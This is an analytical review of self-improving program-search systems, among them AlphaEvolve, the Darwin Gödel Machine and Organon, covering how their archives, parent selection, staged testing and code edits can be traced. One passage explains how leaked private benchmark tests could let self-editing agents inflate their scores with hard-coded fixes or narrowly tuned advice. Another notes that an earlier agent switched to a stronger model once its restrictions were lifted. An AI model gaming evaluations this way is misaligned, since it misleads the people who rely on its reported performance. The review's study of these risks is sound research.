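The top ARC agent on GPT-3.5 is called the "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent". It asks the model for five programs that might solve a puzzle and keeps those that get at least one of the puzzle's examples right. The model then comments on each program in four calls, once as a human reviewer might and three times as an expert on efficiency, readability or simplicity. The agent revises each program three times, then asks the model for a final answer based on the three best.

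Hu and colleagues trace the design back through the archive. A pattern of generating several answers, refining them and combining the best appeared in iteration 3, and many later designs used it. Varied feedback appeared in iteration 5, expert reviewers in iteration 11 and human-like feedback in iteration 12. None of the three feedback ideas scored highly at first, but the researchers say the final agent combined them.

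The order of the entries and the similarity of the code support this history, but they don't rule out others. One of the five hand-designed agents in the starting archive was a debate between models playing different experts. The meta agent could have taken the expert reviewers from that agent, or from what GPT-4o learned in training.

The published code also casts doubt on how much the feedback matters. Before each revision, the agent splits all the comments into words, removes duplicates by putting the words in a Python set, and joins them again. A set doesn't keep its items in order, so a comment such as "the loop reads the wrong row" might reach the model as "row loop wrong reads the". The agent's name and the diagram in the paper both suggest that the feedback arrives as structured text.

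The agent can also make up to 41 model calls per puzzle, whereas the self-consistency baseline samples five answers. Some of the agent's advantage may come from making more attempts and checking them against the examples. Testing the agent without its reviewers, but with the same number of calls, would show how much the reviewers contribute. Hu and colleagues do not report this test.

### How AlphaEvolve works

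AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) searches for better programs in much the same way, but its programs solve outside problems and are not agents. The user supplies a working program, marks the blocks that may change and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. The system keeps its results in a program database, which is an archive in the sense used here.

In each cycle, AlphaEvolve draws a parent and some other programs, called inspirations, from the database. It builds a prompt from their code and scores, along with instructions and any background the user has provided. A Gemini model generates a diff. AlphaEvolve applies the diff to the parent, runs the evaluator on the result and stores the new program.

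The paper illustrates this with an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier program with an average score of 0.513, the current one, which has 0.624, and a request for a new idea. The model's reply contains a claim that the network is too small and two edits, each giving the exact lines to find and their replacements. One edit increases the number of network blocks from three to six, and the other changes the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network during training.

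This format identifies the parent clearly, because the edits only fit a program that contains the old lines. It doesn't separate the effects of the two edits, which share one score. For short programs, AlphaEvolve can ask for a complete rewrite instead, and then the text of the reply no longer identifies one parent.

The database balances improving the best programs against keeping a varied collection. It combines MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into categories and keeps the best in each, with an island model, which divides the population into groups that evolve mostly separately. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and code complexity as characteristics that help maintain variety.

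It is unclear how many failures the database keeps. The pseudocode in Novikov and colleagues' paper adds every new program, but its caption refers only to promising ones. The encryption paper describes a stricter rule, which returns only correct, top-ranked programs to the database. Under that rule, someone reading the database would miss most of the unsuccessful attempts, as would someone reading STOP's chain.

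Evaluating a program can take around 100 hours of computing time, so AlphaEvolve can test programs in a cascade, starting with a small, easy test and giving harder ones only to programs that do well. Programs eliminated early have no scores from the later tests, so they can be compared fairly with the rest only on the tests that both groups completed. Another model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity.

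AlphaEvolve can also evolve its prompts. In a separate step, a model suggests instructions and context for future prompts, and AlphaEvolve stores these in a second database. Explaining why the model wrote a particular diff may therefore require the prompt's history as well as the program's.

### Ablations and two results

Novikov and colleagues tested five versions of AlphaEvolve, each with one component removed or restricted, on a search for faster ways to multiply matrices. One version had no evolution, one had no problem-specific context in its prompt, one didn't evolve its prompts, one could change only a single function, and one used a single small model instead of the usual mixture. Averaged over three runs, all five did worse than the full system. The first two versions also did worse on a geometry problem about how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

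The "no evolution" variant gives the model the same initial program every time. It performs worse, which suggests that building on earlier programs helps. But the variant removes both the improved parents and the inspirations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the inspirations contribute.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found this method. The schoolbook method uses 64 multiplications, and Strassen's 1969 method uses 49 when applied recursively. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they could not be applied recursively to larger matrices. Anyone can check the new method by working through the algebra, without the run record.

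The path the search took is harder to establish. Novikov and colleagues print a diff between the initial matrix program and an evolved one that took 15 mutations to produce. The changes include a different optimiser, random noise in several places, and a penalty that pushes values towards whole and half numbers. As with the ten-round STOP run, the diff doesn't show the order of the changes. Some of them may have contributed nothing, and the ablations don't test them individually.

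In the second result, AlphaEvolve sped up code used to train Gemini, the model family it runs on. The code was a kernel, a low-level routine, for multiplying large matrices on Google's chips. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule for dividing each multiplication into smaller blocks, leaving the mathematics unchanged, and measured the running time on real hardware. The researchers used half of a collection of realistic matrix sizes for the search and held back the rest for testing.

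The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel accounted for about a twentieth of that time. Testing on the held-back sizes makes it less likely that the rule works only on the cases it was tuned for, though the published 23% is an average over all kernels, not just the held-back half.

### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

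*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how Google extended AlphaEvolve to more mathematics. Google also offers AlphaEvolve as a product. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, users should provide code that already works but needs to perform better on measures they choose.

Choosing those measures can take a lot of human work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting how they specified their problems before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. A database from the final run would not show what they learned from earlier runs. A change that a person made to the evaluator weeks before may partly explain why a program is good.

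Open-source systems of the same type include OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks, but this compares new runs with AlphaEvolve's published results. The comparison with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve is better controlled because all three systems had matched budgets. CodeEvolve did better on six of nine problems in that comparison.

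*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) looks more closely at the archive in Meta Agent Search. It treats choosing which earlier designs to show the meta agent as a separate step, and questions the assumption that a meta agent learns effectively from one iteration to the next. If the meta agent saw only a few designs at a time and the run recorded which ones, a reader would have far fewer possible influences to consider.

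Other successors change the search itself. EvoX evolves its strategies for choosing parents and inspirations. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Organon*, with an agent that can revise its whole search loop, its diagnostic tools and its procedure for making revisions, while the official evaluator and budget stay fixed. They report that Organon beat the competing search frameworks on all ten programming-contest problems in one benchmark, and that its average score on held-out tests was 20.5% higher than EvoX's. Organon also keeps a history of its revisions, which a system with a fixed search program doesn't need.

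The most useful follow-up for reading run records is EvoTrace, a dataset introduced in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). It contains 121 runs from OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve, with 10,672 different programs. Each run includes the full source code, parent links, scores, and the prompts and context given to the model. The dataset was released with software that can repeat a recorded step with a different prompt or model.

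### Whether these systems improve themselves

Ren and colleagues define self-improvement as a process in which a system produces and adopts updates to its own model or scaffold, including its memory and prompts. Elsewhere they describe it more strictly, as a system's ability to inspect and modify its own optimisation mechanisms.

Both systems can reasonably be called self-improving under the broad definition. The archive in Meta Agent Search acts as a memory, so GPT-4o can propose a design in iteration 20 that it would not have proposed in iteration 1. AlphaEvolve has a similar memory and also evolves its prompts. Novikov and colleagues add that the faster kernel is a case of Gemini optimising its own training.

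Meta Agent Search does not meet the strict definition because its meta agent is fixed. Hu and colleagues leave improving the meta agent to future work. AlphaEvolve likewise leaves its main loop and its rule for choosing programs unchanged.

The Gemini result does little to change this. Engineers chose the kernel as a target, deployed the new code and trained the next model. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that the feedback takes months. Cutting training time by 1% also doesn't by itself produce a model that is better at searching for programs. If this counted as self-improvement, any coding assistant whose suggestions ended up in its developer's training software would count too.

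A stronger reason to include AlphaEvolve is that it evolves its prompts, which are part of its own scaffold. The matrix search did worse without the evolved prompts, so AlphaEvolve can fairly be said to improve one of its own components during a run, while Meta Agent Search only accumulates examples.

### Why an archive is not yet a lineage

A lineage tree gives each program one parent, but in Meta Agent Search the prompt includes every design in the archive, and any of them could have influenced the next one. Because the meta agent is told to avoid repeating earlier designs, an old agent can also influence a new one by leading the meta agent to try something different, and comparing the two agents' code would reveal no connection.

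AlphaEvolve has a parent for each program, but the inspirations also make it hard to tell where a change came from. In an invented example, the parent schedules jobs by size, and one inspiration, A, contains a tie-breaking rule. The new program has the parent's code plus a tie-breaking rule. The model may have copied the rule from A or written it from general knowledge of scheduling.

Repeating the step with and without A in the prompt can help show A's average influence, but it can't settle whether A affected the original reply. Suppose the model adds a tie-breaking rule in 60 of 100 replies when the prompt includes A, and in 40 of 100 when it doesn't. The standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points, so A probably makes the rule more likely. But if A never discourages the rule, around two-thirds of the programs written with A in the prompt that have the rule would have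 had it without A.

It also takes many more model calls when there are several inspirations. If another program, B, contains the same rule, removing either A or B alone may change nothing, so detecting the rule's effect requires removing both. Three inspirations can be included or left out in eight combinations, which at 100 replies each means 800 model calls to study one edit. An archive of 29 designs has more than 500 million combinations.

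Indirect influences add to the problem, since each parent and inspiration had its own parent and inspirations. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the chain of parents from the best program back to the start was short, with a median of six links in mathematical tasks and four in programming contests. But with one parent and three inspirations per program, going back four steps gives up to 256 ancestor positions, in runs of only 100 iterations. Most of a run's earlier programs could have contributed to the best one, including many outside its line of parents.

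Even a diff against the correct parent can make old code look new. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added during the search were exact copies of lines the run had previously deleted. The model may have seen such a line in another program in the prompt, or written it again without seeing it. Searching the earlier versions would show that the line is old, but not how the model came to add it again.

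An earlier program can also influence a later one through the solutions it finds, rather than through its code. For many of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, each new search program started from the best solution an earlier program had found and had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Novikov and colleagues note that the final solutions often came from a succession of programs, with the early ones good at large gains and the later ones good at fine adjustments. Rerunning only the last program from a random start might therefore give a much worse result.

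## A lineage tree: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) avoids much of this ambiguity by making each new agent from one earlier agent. The prompt for each edit includes the parent's code but no other code from the archive, so the parent-child links form a true lineage tree. Zhang and colleagues published the tree from their main run and all the code changes that led to the best agent.

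### One iteration

A run starts from a small coding agent with two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other views files and replaces their entire contents. A single prompt gives the agent the location of the code, the problem to solve and instructions for running the project's tests. The model decides which tool to use at each step.

Each iteration has five steps:

1. The outer program, which runs the search, draws a parent from the archive.
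2. A separate model, o1, usually reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a coding task, with its own codebase as the repository to change. The edited copy is the child.
4. The evaluator tests the child on tasks from SWE-bench Verified.
5. The outer program adds the child to the archive if it compiles and can still edit code. Otherwise it discards the child.

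The first edit in the winning lineage is typical. The starting agent wrote a function to detect patches that are empty or change only test files, since these can't fix a bug. It also wrote five tests for the function and changed its own main loop to try again when a patch fails the check. The child agent could then make up to three attempts at each task.

Agents can rewrite their prompts, tools and workflow in this way, but they cannot change the outer program. The rule for choosing parents, the rule for keeping children, the prompt given to o1 and the benchmark all stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues leave making this outer program editable to future work, because improving it as well could take far more compute.

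The model's weights also stay fixed. However, the agent's own code names the model it calls, so an edit could in principle switch to a stronger one, as Gödel Agent did when its restrictions were lifted. The best agent did not do this, since the printed diffs leave the line naming the model unchanged.

### Choosing a parent

The outer program gives each agent a weight and draws parents in proportion to it:

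$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

Here α*ᵢ* is the agent's score as a fraction and *nᵢ* is the number of its working children. The left-hand factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and equals one half at a score of 50%. The right-hand factor halves the weight when an agent has one working child, cuts it to a third when it has two, and so on. The rule skips any agent with a perfect score.

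Suppose the archive holds two agents. One scores 20% and has no children, so its weight is about 0.047. The other scores 50% and has four working children, so its weight is 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.10. The program draws the weaker agent with probability 0.047 ÷ 0.147, or about a third of the time. If the rule ignored children, the weaker agent's chance would be 9%.

Luck in testing also affects the draw. If an agent that really solves 20% of tasks happens to score 25%, its weight rises by 60%, from 0.047 to 0.076, so it will probably have more children.

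The rule counts only working children, so an agent whose children all fail keeps its full weight. The search can return to such an agent repeatedly without adding anything to the tree.

Later systems choose parents differently, partly because an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. It then draws a plausible success rate for each clade at random, given the results so far, and continues from the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so it still has a chance of being chosen. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) presents a method that ranks agents across the tree by pairwise comparisons and uses the ranking to draw parents.

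The DGM's rule is easier to check afterwards, because anyone who knows the order of the attempts, the scores and the number of working children at each point can recalculate the probability of every draw.

### Testing in stages

Testing every agent on all of SWE-bench Verified would have cost too much, so Zhang and colleagues tested agents in stages. Each agent first attempted 10 tasks to check that it could still edit code, and agents that passed attempted another 50. An agent that solved more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive attempted 140 more.

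The paper lists every task, which makes it possible to count how many come from each software project:

| Tasks attempted | Django (web framework) | Sphinx (documentation tool) | Astropy (astronomy library) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| 200 | 153 | 25 | 22 |

Sphinx makes up 42% of the 60-task set but only 12.5% of the 200-task set, so an agent's percentage can change when it moves from the smaller set to the larger one, even if its ability doesn't. For example, a hypothetical agent that solves 60% of Django and Astropy tasks but only 20% of Sphinx tasks would solve 26 of the first 60 tasks, or 43%. If it qualified for the larger set, it would solve 110 of 200, or 55%, and its weight as a parent would nearly double.

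The top-two rule also makes the number of tasks an agent attempts depend on when it appears in the run. An agent with 42% might attempt all 200 tasks early on, when it has little competition, but only 60 if it appears later. In the published tree, the colour of each node's border shows how many tasks the agent attempted.

The ten-task check is also limited because it uses Django bugs, while a parent agent has to edit its own codebase. An agent could pass the check and still be poor at improving itself.

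### The main run

The main SWE-bench run had 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, with two iterations running at a time. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to solve tasks and to edit themselves. The best score in the archive rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent built by people, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model. As of April 2025, it was the highest-scoring open-source entry whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. The DGM started from a very basic agent and ended up about level with OpenHands, though behind closed-source systems.

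The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Most of the money probably went to testing. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing one agent on 60 tasks costs $350, so 60-task tests of the 41 new agents, out of 80, that could still edit code would alone cost about $14,000. The better agents also cost more to run than the starting agent, partly because they make several attempts at each task.

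### The winning lineage

The paper prints six diffs that lead from the starting agent to the best one:

| Edit | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Detects patches that are empty or change only tests, and tries again |
| 2 | Lets the agent view a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file |
| 3 | Replaces an exact piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file |
| 4 | Summarises older messages when the conversation is too long for the model |
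| 5 | Collects up to three patches, tests each one and picks the best |
| 6 | Shows each new attempt the earlier patches and their test results |

Edits 2 and 3 improve a tool, while edits 1, 5 and 6 change the workflow around the model. As with SICA's edits, none adds knowledge about a particular kind of bug.

The diffs include details that the summaries leave out. For example, the check in edit 1 counts a file as a test only if its path begins with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`, so it would accept a patch that changes only `package/tests/test_table.py`.

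Edit 5 ranks patches using a function called `score_tie_breaker`, but the unchanged lines in the diff for edit 1 show that the agent's main file was already importing that function. The code for running regression tests was already there too. The DGM combined these existing parts into a new workflow.

### Dips in the score

In the best agent's lineage, a child scored below its parent twice, at iterations 4 and 56, but a later descendant beat all its predecessors. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, calls such lower-scoring ancestors "instrumental" in discovering features that led to later breakthroughs in its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

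The tree supports part of this claim. The best agent's ancestors include some that scored below their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would not have produced this lineage. But small drops in score are common enough to need no special explanation. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, compared 39 children from the DGM run with their parents, using only the tasks both had attempted. The children scored 1.1 percentage points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2. A typical edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six others.

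If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, about four children in ten would score below their parents, so two dips in six edits would not be unusual. Some dips may also be measurement error, since the run tested each agent only once. In He's analysis, the noise from retesting has a standard deviation of up to about three points, assuming this noise is similar across the DGM runs. A child scored on 60 tasks might also appear to fall below a parent scored on 200 just because the mix of tasks differs.

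A version of the DGM that always branched from the highest scorer ended lower, at 39.7%, which is some evidence that keeping weaker agents helps the search. That result doesn't show that the agents at these two dips contributed anything their higher-scoring relatives lacked.

### Why node 24 has so many descendants

Zhang and colleagues single out node 24, the agent produced by edit 3, as a key innovation that led to an "explosion" of further innovations. It scored 40.5%, which must be 81 of 200 tasks, because no whole number of tasks out of 60 gives that percentage.

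Large families result partly from the selection rule. A childless agent scoring 40.5% has a weight of about 0.28, six times that of a childless agent scoring 20%. Even if edits to both agents were equally likely to succeed, the stronger one would at first produce six times as many children. After five working children, its weight falls to about 0.047, the same as that of the childless agent at 20%, but those five children can now become parents themselves.

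These children also tend to start with high scores. In He's analysis, when one parent scored ten points higher than another, its children scored about 6.5 points higher on average. Most of a parent's measured advantage therefore passes to its children, so a high score among node 24's descendants is, by itself, weak evidence about the edits that produced them.

A better test of whether node 24 was unusually good to build on would compare, for each parent, the share of attempts that worked and improved on that parent's score. That calculation has to include the failed attempts, which are missing from the archive.

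### The agents missing from the tree

In the main run, 41 of the 80 generated agents (51.3%) could still edit code. Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the DGM, one in which the starting agent did all the editing and one with no archive, in which the newest working agent always edited itself. In each of these, 26 of 80 agents (32.5%) worked.

The researchers credit both self-improvement and the archive for the higher share. If every attempt were independent, the 19-point gap would be about 2.4 standard errors, which would be fairly strong evidence of a difference. But attempts within a run are not independent, since a weakness in one agent can pass to many descendants, and each figure comes from a single run. Without an archive, letting agents edit themselves was not enough to raise the share.

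The admission rule kept 39 of the main run's attempts, nearly half, out of the archive, so an agent with two children in the tree may have had more than two attempts.

The discarded agents may also have contained good ideas with small mistakes. In edit 2, the description of the new viewing option used two settings, `minItems` and `maxItems`, to require exactly two line numbers, and Claude's interface accepted them. In the separate run on the Polyglot benchmark, which tested agents with o3-mini, o1 was told that these settings are not permitted. The same edit would presumably have broken the agent there, and the archive would contain no record of a feature that worked well elsewhere.

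Looking only at working agents can make a type of edit seem much more reliable than it is. The DGM sometimes gives a parent a goal written by the designers instead of a proposal based on a failed task. One such goal is to handle conversations too long for the model to read. In He's analysis of the three SWE-bench runs, every working child that came from this goal and attempted at least 50 tasks hit the length limit less often than its parent, so the goal looks completely successful if the children that didn't work are left out.

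But only 18% of attempts with this goal produced such a child, compared with 40% of other attempts. Across all attempts, six of the 34 with the goal produced a working child that hit the limit less often, as did 26 of the 206 without it. After adjusting for which parents were eligible for the goal, the difference was three percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36).

Those 240 attempts amount to 80 from each of the three runs, so the released logs include the discarded agents. In its announcement, Sakana AI says the archive provides a "traceable lineage of every change". That is accurate for the agents the archive kept, but tracing the others requires the logs.

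### What a parent link proves

A parent link in the DGM shows that the child's code began as a copy of the parent's and that the parent made the edits. In the version where the starting agent did all the editing, a link shows only where the code came from.

The printed diffs let a reader check part of this history. Git, the software that produced them, gives each version of a file a short fingerprint based on its contents. The main program file changes in edits 1, 5 and 6, with these fingerprints:

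```
edit 1:  2cd395a → 9a2cc2f
edit 5:  9a2cc2f → 3f1bc1d
edit 6:  3f1bc1d → 588938d
```

Each edit starts from exactly the file that the previous edit left, so no change to this file is missing between them. The fingerprints identify only a file's contents. Two agents with identical copies would have the same fingerprint, so the run still needs to save each child's parent.

A parent link doesn't prove that the ancestor's feature was necessary, because another branch might have produced the same feature later. Early in the run, according to He, three failures from two software projects and two different parents led o1 to propose the same change, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting a whole file. Since no prompt included code from another branch, the repetition probably came from the similar starting code and o1's tendencies. If the search had lost one agent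 with finer editing tools, o1 would quite likely have proposed such tools again, although a different implementation might have worked less well.

A feature inherited from an ancestor may also no longer serve its original purpose. After edit 1, the agent made up to three attempts at a task and stopped at the first valid patch. Edit 5 made it collect three valid patches but kept the limit of three attempts, so the best agent makes three attempts at every task. It still rejects patches that fail the check, but it has no spare attempt to replace them.

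Two experiments could test whether a feature was necessary. To find out whether the search depended on node 24, researchers would have to remove that agent from the archive and repeat the rest of the run, preferably several times, which would be expensive because a full run costs roughly $22,000. To find out whether the best agent needs text replacement, they could remove it from the agent's code and test the agent again.

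The second experiment is much cheaper, but just deleting text replacement would give a misleading answer. Edit 3 removed the old command for overwriting files when it added text replacement, and the remaining `create` command does not work on existing files. Without text replacement, the agent could change those files only through shell commands. A fair test would restore the old overwrite command, so that it compares two ways of editing a file.

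## How a change arose: from a failure log to a code edit

A parent link shows whose code an agent started from, but not why the code changed. To find that out, a reader has to follow the edit from the evidence that prompted it to the code that resulted, and then check whether the new code ever ran. In the DGM, the parts of this chain sit in different files:

| Link | Question | Where to look in a DGM run |
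|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What went wrong? | The log of a task that the parent failed |
| Diagnosis | What does a model take the cause to be? | o1's reply to that log |
| Proposal | What should change? | The problem statement that the parent receives |
| Diff | What did change? | The parent's edits to its own code |
| Adoption | Did the new version stay? | The archive |
| Later use | Did the new code run? | The child's logs on later tasks |

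Other systems have fewer steps between a failure and a code edit. STOP's seed improver just prompts GPT-4 for better versions of a program, so it produces no failure log or separate diagnosis.

### The diagnosis in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The main text of the DGM paper describes each parent agent as analysing its own logs and proposing the next feature. In the experiments, however, o1 did both, using a fixed prompt written by the researchers, so an agent could influence which feature came next only by failing different tasks.

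*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) compares several designs and concludes that the DGM has no evolving meta agent, because a separate procedure proposes its modifications. This is a strict reading, since the agent that writes the edits does evolve, but it is correct for the step that chooses what to edit.

The diagnosis prompt also contained the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, which the parent had no access to while working on it. So o1 could read what a correct solution had to do, and its proposal could pass some of that information to a child that would soon attempt the same task. In the worst case, the child's code would detect a particular Django bug and return the fix.

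Zhang and colleagues report that they monitored the code changes, found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, and saw mostly improvements to coding ability. None of the six edits in the winning lineage contains an answer to a task, but checking for hard-coded answers would catch only the most obvious kind of leak. Suppose the private tests for several failed tasks all check the wording of error messages, and o1 proposes that the agent always test error messages. That advice contains no answers and would look sensible to a reviewer, but it would help more on these tasks than on most others.

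Tasks that o1 never saw are a better check. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. Leaked SWE-bench tests are unlikely to explain that gain, though they could have inflated the SWE-bench score.

Later experiments differ in whether the agents see the tests. *Mendel Gödel Machine* hides the private tests from its agents throughout the search. Yang and colleagues compared their method with two others, in which they gave the editing agents the official tests after each task was finished. Their own method uses no benchmark tasks during the search.

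### One goal, two ways to edit a file

The DGM's original editing tool overwrote whole files, so to fix one line, the agent had to reproduce every other line correctly. "Add finer-grained editing" is an obvious proposal, but it doesn't specify how the new tool should work.

An agent can edit a file by position, giving a line number or the location of a token (a short piece of text, such as a word or symbol) along with the replacement. Node 24, the agent with many descendants, instead edits by content. It quotes a piece of text that occurs only once in the file, and the tool replaces it.

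Edits that specify a line number and edits that quote the existing text fail in different ways. If a function starts at line 40 and the agent inserts two lines above it, the function moves to line 42, and an edit still aimed at line 40 changes the wrong code, possibly without any error. An edit that quotes the function's text still works. If the agent misquotes the text, or the text occurs twice, the tool can refuse the edit and return the reason to the model.

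Zhang and colleagues report that implementations of finer-grained editing varied greatly and led to very different performance. They present this as an advantage of the archive, because the search can try several versions of an idea. The variation also makes a list of proposals a poor substitute for the diffs, because two agents with the same entry, "finer-grained editing", could contain tools that behave quite differently.

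### Edits based on comparisons

A single failure is weak evidence about what an agent needs. The agent may have a general weakness, or it may have misread one unusual task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which draws parents by the results of whole clades, by giving the editing agent more to compare. Its three kinds of edit take their names from genetics:

| Kind of edit | Evidence |
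|---|---|
| Clonal mutation | One agent's log on a task it failed |
| Reaction-norm mutation | One agent's logs on two tasks, at least one of them failed |
| Cross-lineage hybridization | Logs of two agents from different lineages on the same task, which at least one of them failed |

Hybridization edits one agent after comparing two agents' attempts at the same task, without copying code between them. If one agent solved the task, the other reads the successful log and adapts any useful behaviour to its own code. If both failed, the system usually edits the agent from the stronger lineage. The child has one parent in the tree, although its edit drew on two agents. To make such comparisons more common, the system favours tasks that at least one agent has already failed.

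The paper supports the idea with a simple model. An agent has a set of capabilities, some of them defective, and solves a task only if every capability the task needs is working. An edit of type σ picks one capability ℓ from a set of suspects, *C*, which depends on the evidence *E*. If *M*(*a*) is the set of agent *a*'s defects and *s* is the chance of repairing a defect once the editor has picked it, the chance of a successful repair is

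$$p_f^{\sigma} = s \cdot \Pr_{\ell \sim C_\sigma(E)}\left[\ell \in M(a)\right]$$

Suppose a task needs five capabilities and fails because one of them is defective. The editor has a one-in-five chance of picking the right one. If a second task fails because of the same defect and shares only two capabilities with the first, the chance rises to one in two.

Comparing two failures works only if they have the same cause. An agent might fail one task because it searched the wrong files and another because it ran out of time, and an editor looking for a shared cause could invent one. The paper's proof assumes that the comparisons are sound. Its simulation also uses a preset value for the advantage of comparative edits, and when that value is zero, the method performs about as well as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The simulation therefore shows the benefit of better diagnoses without testing whether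 comparisons produce them.

The experiments are more direct evidence. Both methods started from the same agent, used the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and had a budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 edits:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified subset | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The gap between the two methods is three tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench and much larger on Polyglot. The paper describes the Polyglot subset as having 60 tasks, but the percentages fit a total of 59, which would mean 30, 46 and 55 tasks solved.

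The ablations on Polyglot are hard to interpret. The best agent solved 47 tasks (79.7%) without reaction-norm mutation and 44 (74.6%) without hybridization. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses neither, solved 46. Either kind of edit on its own therefore brought almost no gain over single-failure edits, and the lead appeared only when both were used. The paper takes the ablation scores as evidence that both kinds contribute. The two may work well together, or the full run may have been lucky. The paper acknowledges that cost limited the number of independent runs.

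The agent evolved on Polyglot also did better on tasks that the search hadn't used. It scored 26.7% on a subset of SWE-bench Pro, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored 55.0%, compared with 41.7% and 43.3% respectively. These results suggest that its edits were useful beyond Polyglot, but they cover only one evolved agent from each method.

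### From a proposed revision to one in use

A code edit can become part of an agent without ever affecting what the agent does. Organon, the agent that revises its own search loop, keeps records detailed enough to show when this happens. Ahmed and colleagues analysed one complete run on each of 21 tasks. The records include the agent's full session, the reason it gave for each new component, every activation and withdrawal of a component, and the parent and score of each candidate program.

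They divide a revision into five stages: proposing it, defining it in code, activating it, using it in later search, and observing its effects. They count it as a change to the agent only if it was both activated and used.

In two runs, the agent replaced a revision before producing any candidates with it, in one case because it realised before activation that part of its new search code could never run. In several runs, the revised search loop wrote its own instructions for the worker agents and bypassed the component registered for that job, so a reader who looked only at that component would misunderstand the search policy.

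| Measure | Result across 21 runs |
|---|---|
| Candidates attempted before the first revision | Median 4, range 1–8 |
| Activated revisions per run | Median 11, range 2–22 |
| Runs that changed how parents are chosen | 19 |
| Runs that built new diagnostic tools | 19 |
| Runs that restructured the search loop | 16 |
| Runs that combined material from different candidates | 14 |
| Runs that explicitly withdrew a revision | 12 |

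The runs activated 232 revisions in total. In 14 of the 21 runs, at least 70% of the improvement in score came after the first revision. But most runs had a budget of 100 candidates and the first revision came after at most eight candidates, so much of the improvement could have come after that point even if the revisions had done nothing.

The run on LayerNorm, a task to speed up a common neural-network operation, has better evidence, because a very small correction to one failed candidate made the cause of the failures clear. Seven of the first eight candidates failed because the evaluator recognised a certain import line only if it wasn't indented. With that line moved, one failed candidate ran 12.44 times as fast as the reference code. The agent then added the rule to its workers' instructions, and the next batch included a program 15.98 times as fast as the reference.

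#### A revision about program size

The run on AHC026, a programming-contest problem about stacks of boxes, shows a longer chain:

1. After about 50 attempts, the agent compared the results of its major redesigns with the size of the programs they started from. All the large gains had started from programs of about 27 KB or less. Ten redesigns of larger programs had gained nothing.
2. It reorganised parent selection and worker roles around compact programs.
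3. It found that its survival rule, which kept the highest scorers, had discarded every compact program. It changed the rule to preserve one.
4. The new rule kept the smallest compact program instead of the best one, so the agent corrected that too.
5. The preserved program still had no children. A faulty condition prevented the search from selecting a compact program when there was only one. After the agent fixed this, the program had six children.

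The run's best program came from small refinements on the main line of programs and scored 9,488.82, up from 9,258.80 at the start. The record gives little reason to credit the size rule with this result, though it shows very clearly where the rule came from.

The agent may also have been wrong about why size mattered. If programs grew longer as they improved, the longer parents would have been harder to beat because their scores were already higher. Comparing redesigns of short and long programs with similar scores would help separate the effect of length from that of score.

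#### Withdrawn and faulty revisions

The agent undid some revisions after measuring their results. In the AHC026 run, it increased the number of simultaneous workers from five to eight, found that output fell from 0.269 to 0.205 candidates per minute, and went back to five. In a run on the cost of moving data between cloud providers, it used one batch to check whether each configuration was already optimal. All 12 attempts tied the existing best, so it restored an earlier version of the search but kept the programs and diagnostic tools it had gained since.

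A revision may have helped even if the agent later withdrew it. On another contest problem, AHC046, the agent tried a different model for three candidates, one of which set the run's final record, and then returned to the default for its last four attempts.

An active revision may not do what its author intended. In the AHC025 run, a survival rule sorted the programs in the wrong order and kept the five weakest. In the AHC024 run, the agent meant to mix repair, refinement and exploration, but 28 of 32 attempts received the repair instruction. The agent found both faults by comparing the records with what should have happened. It never found a sign error that made another run favour the wrong kinds of attempt.

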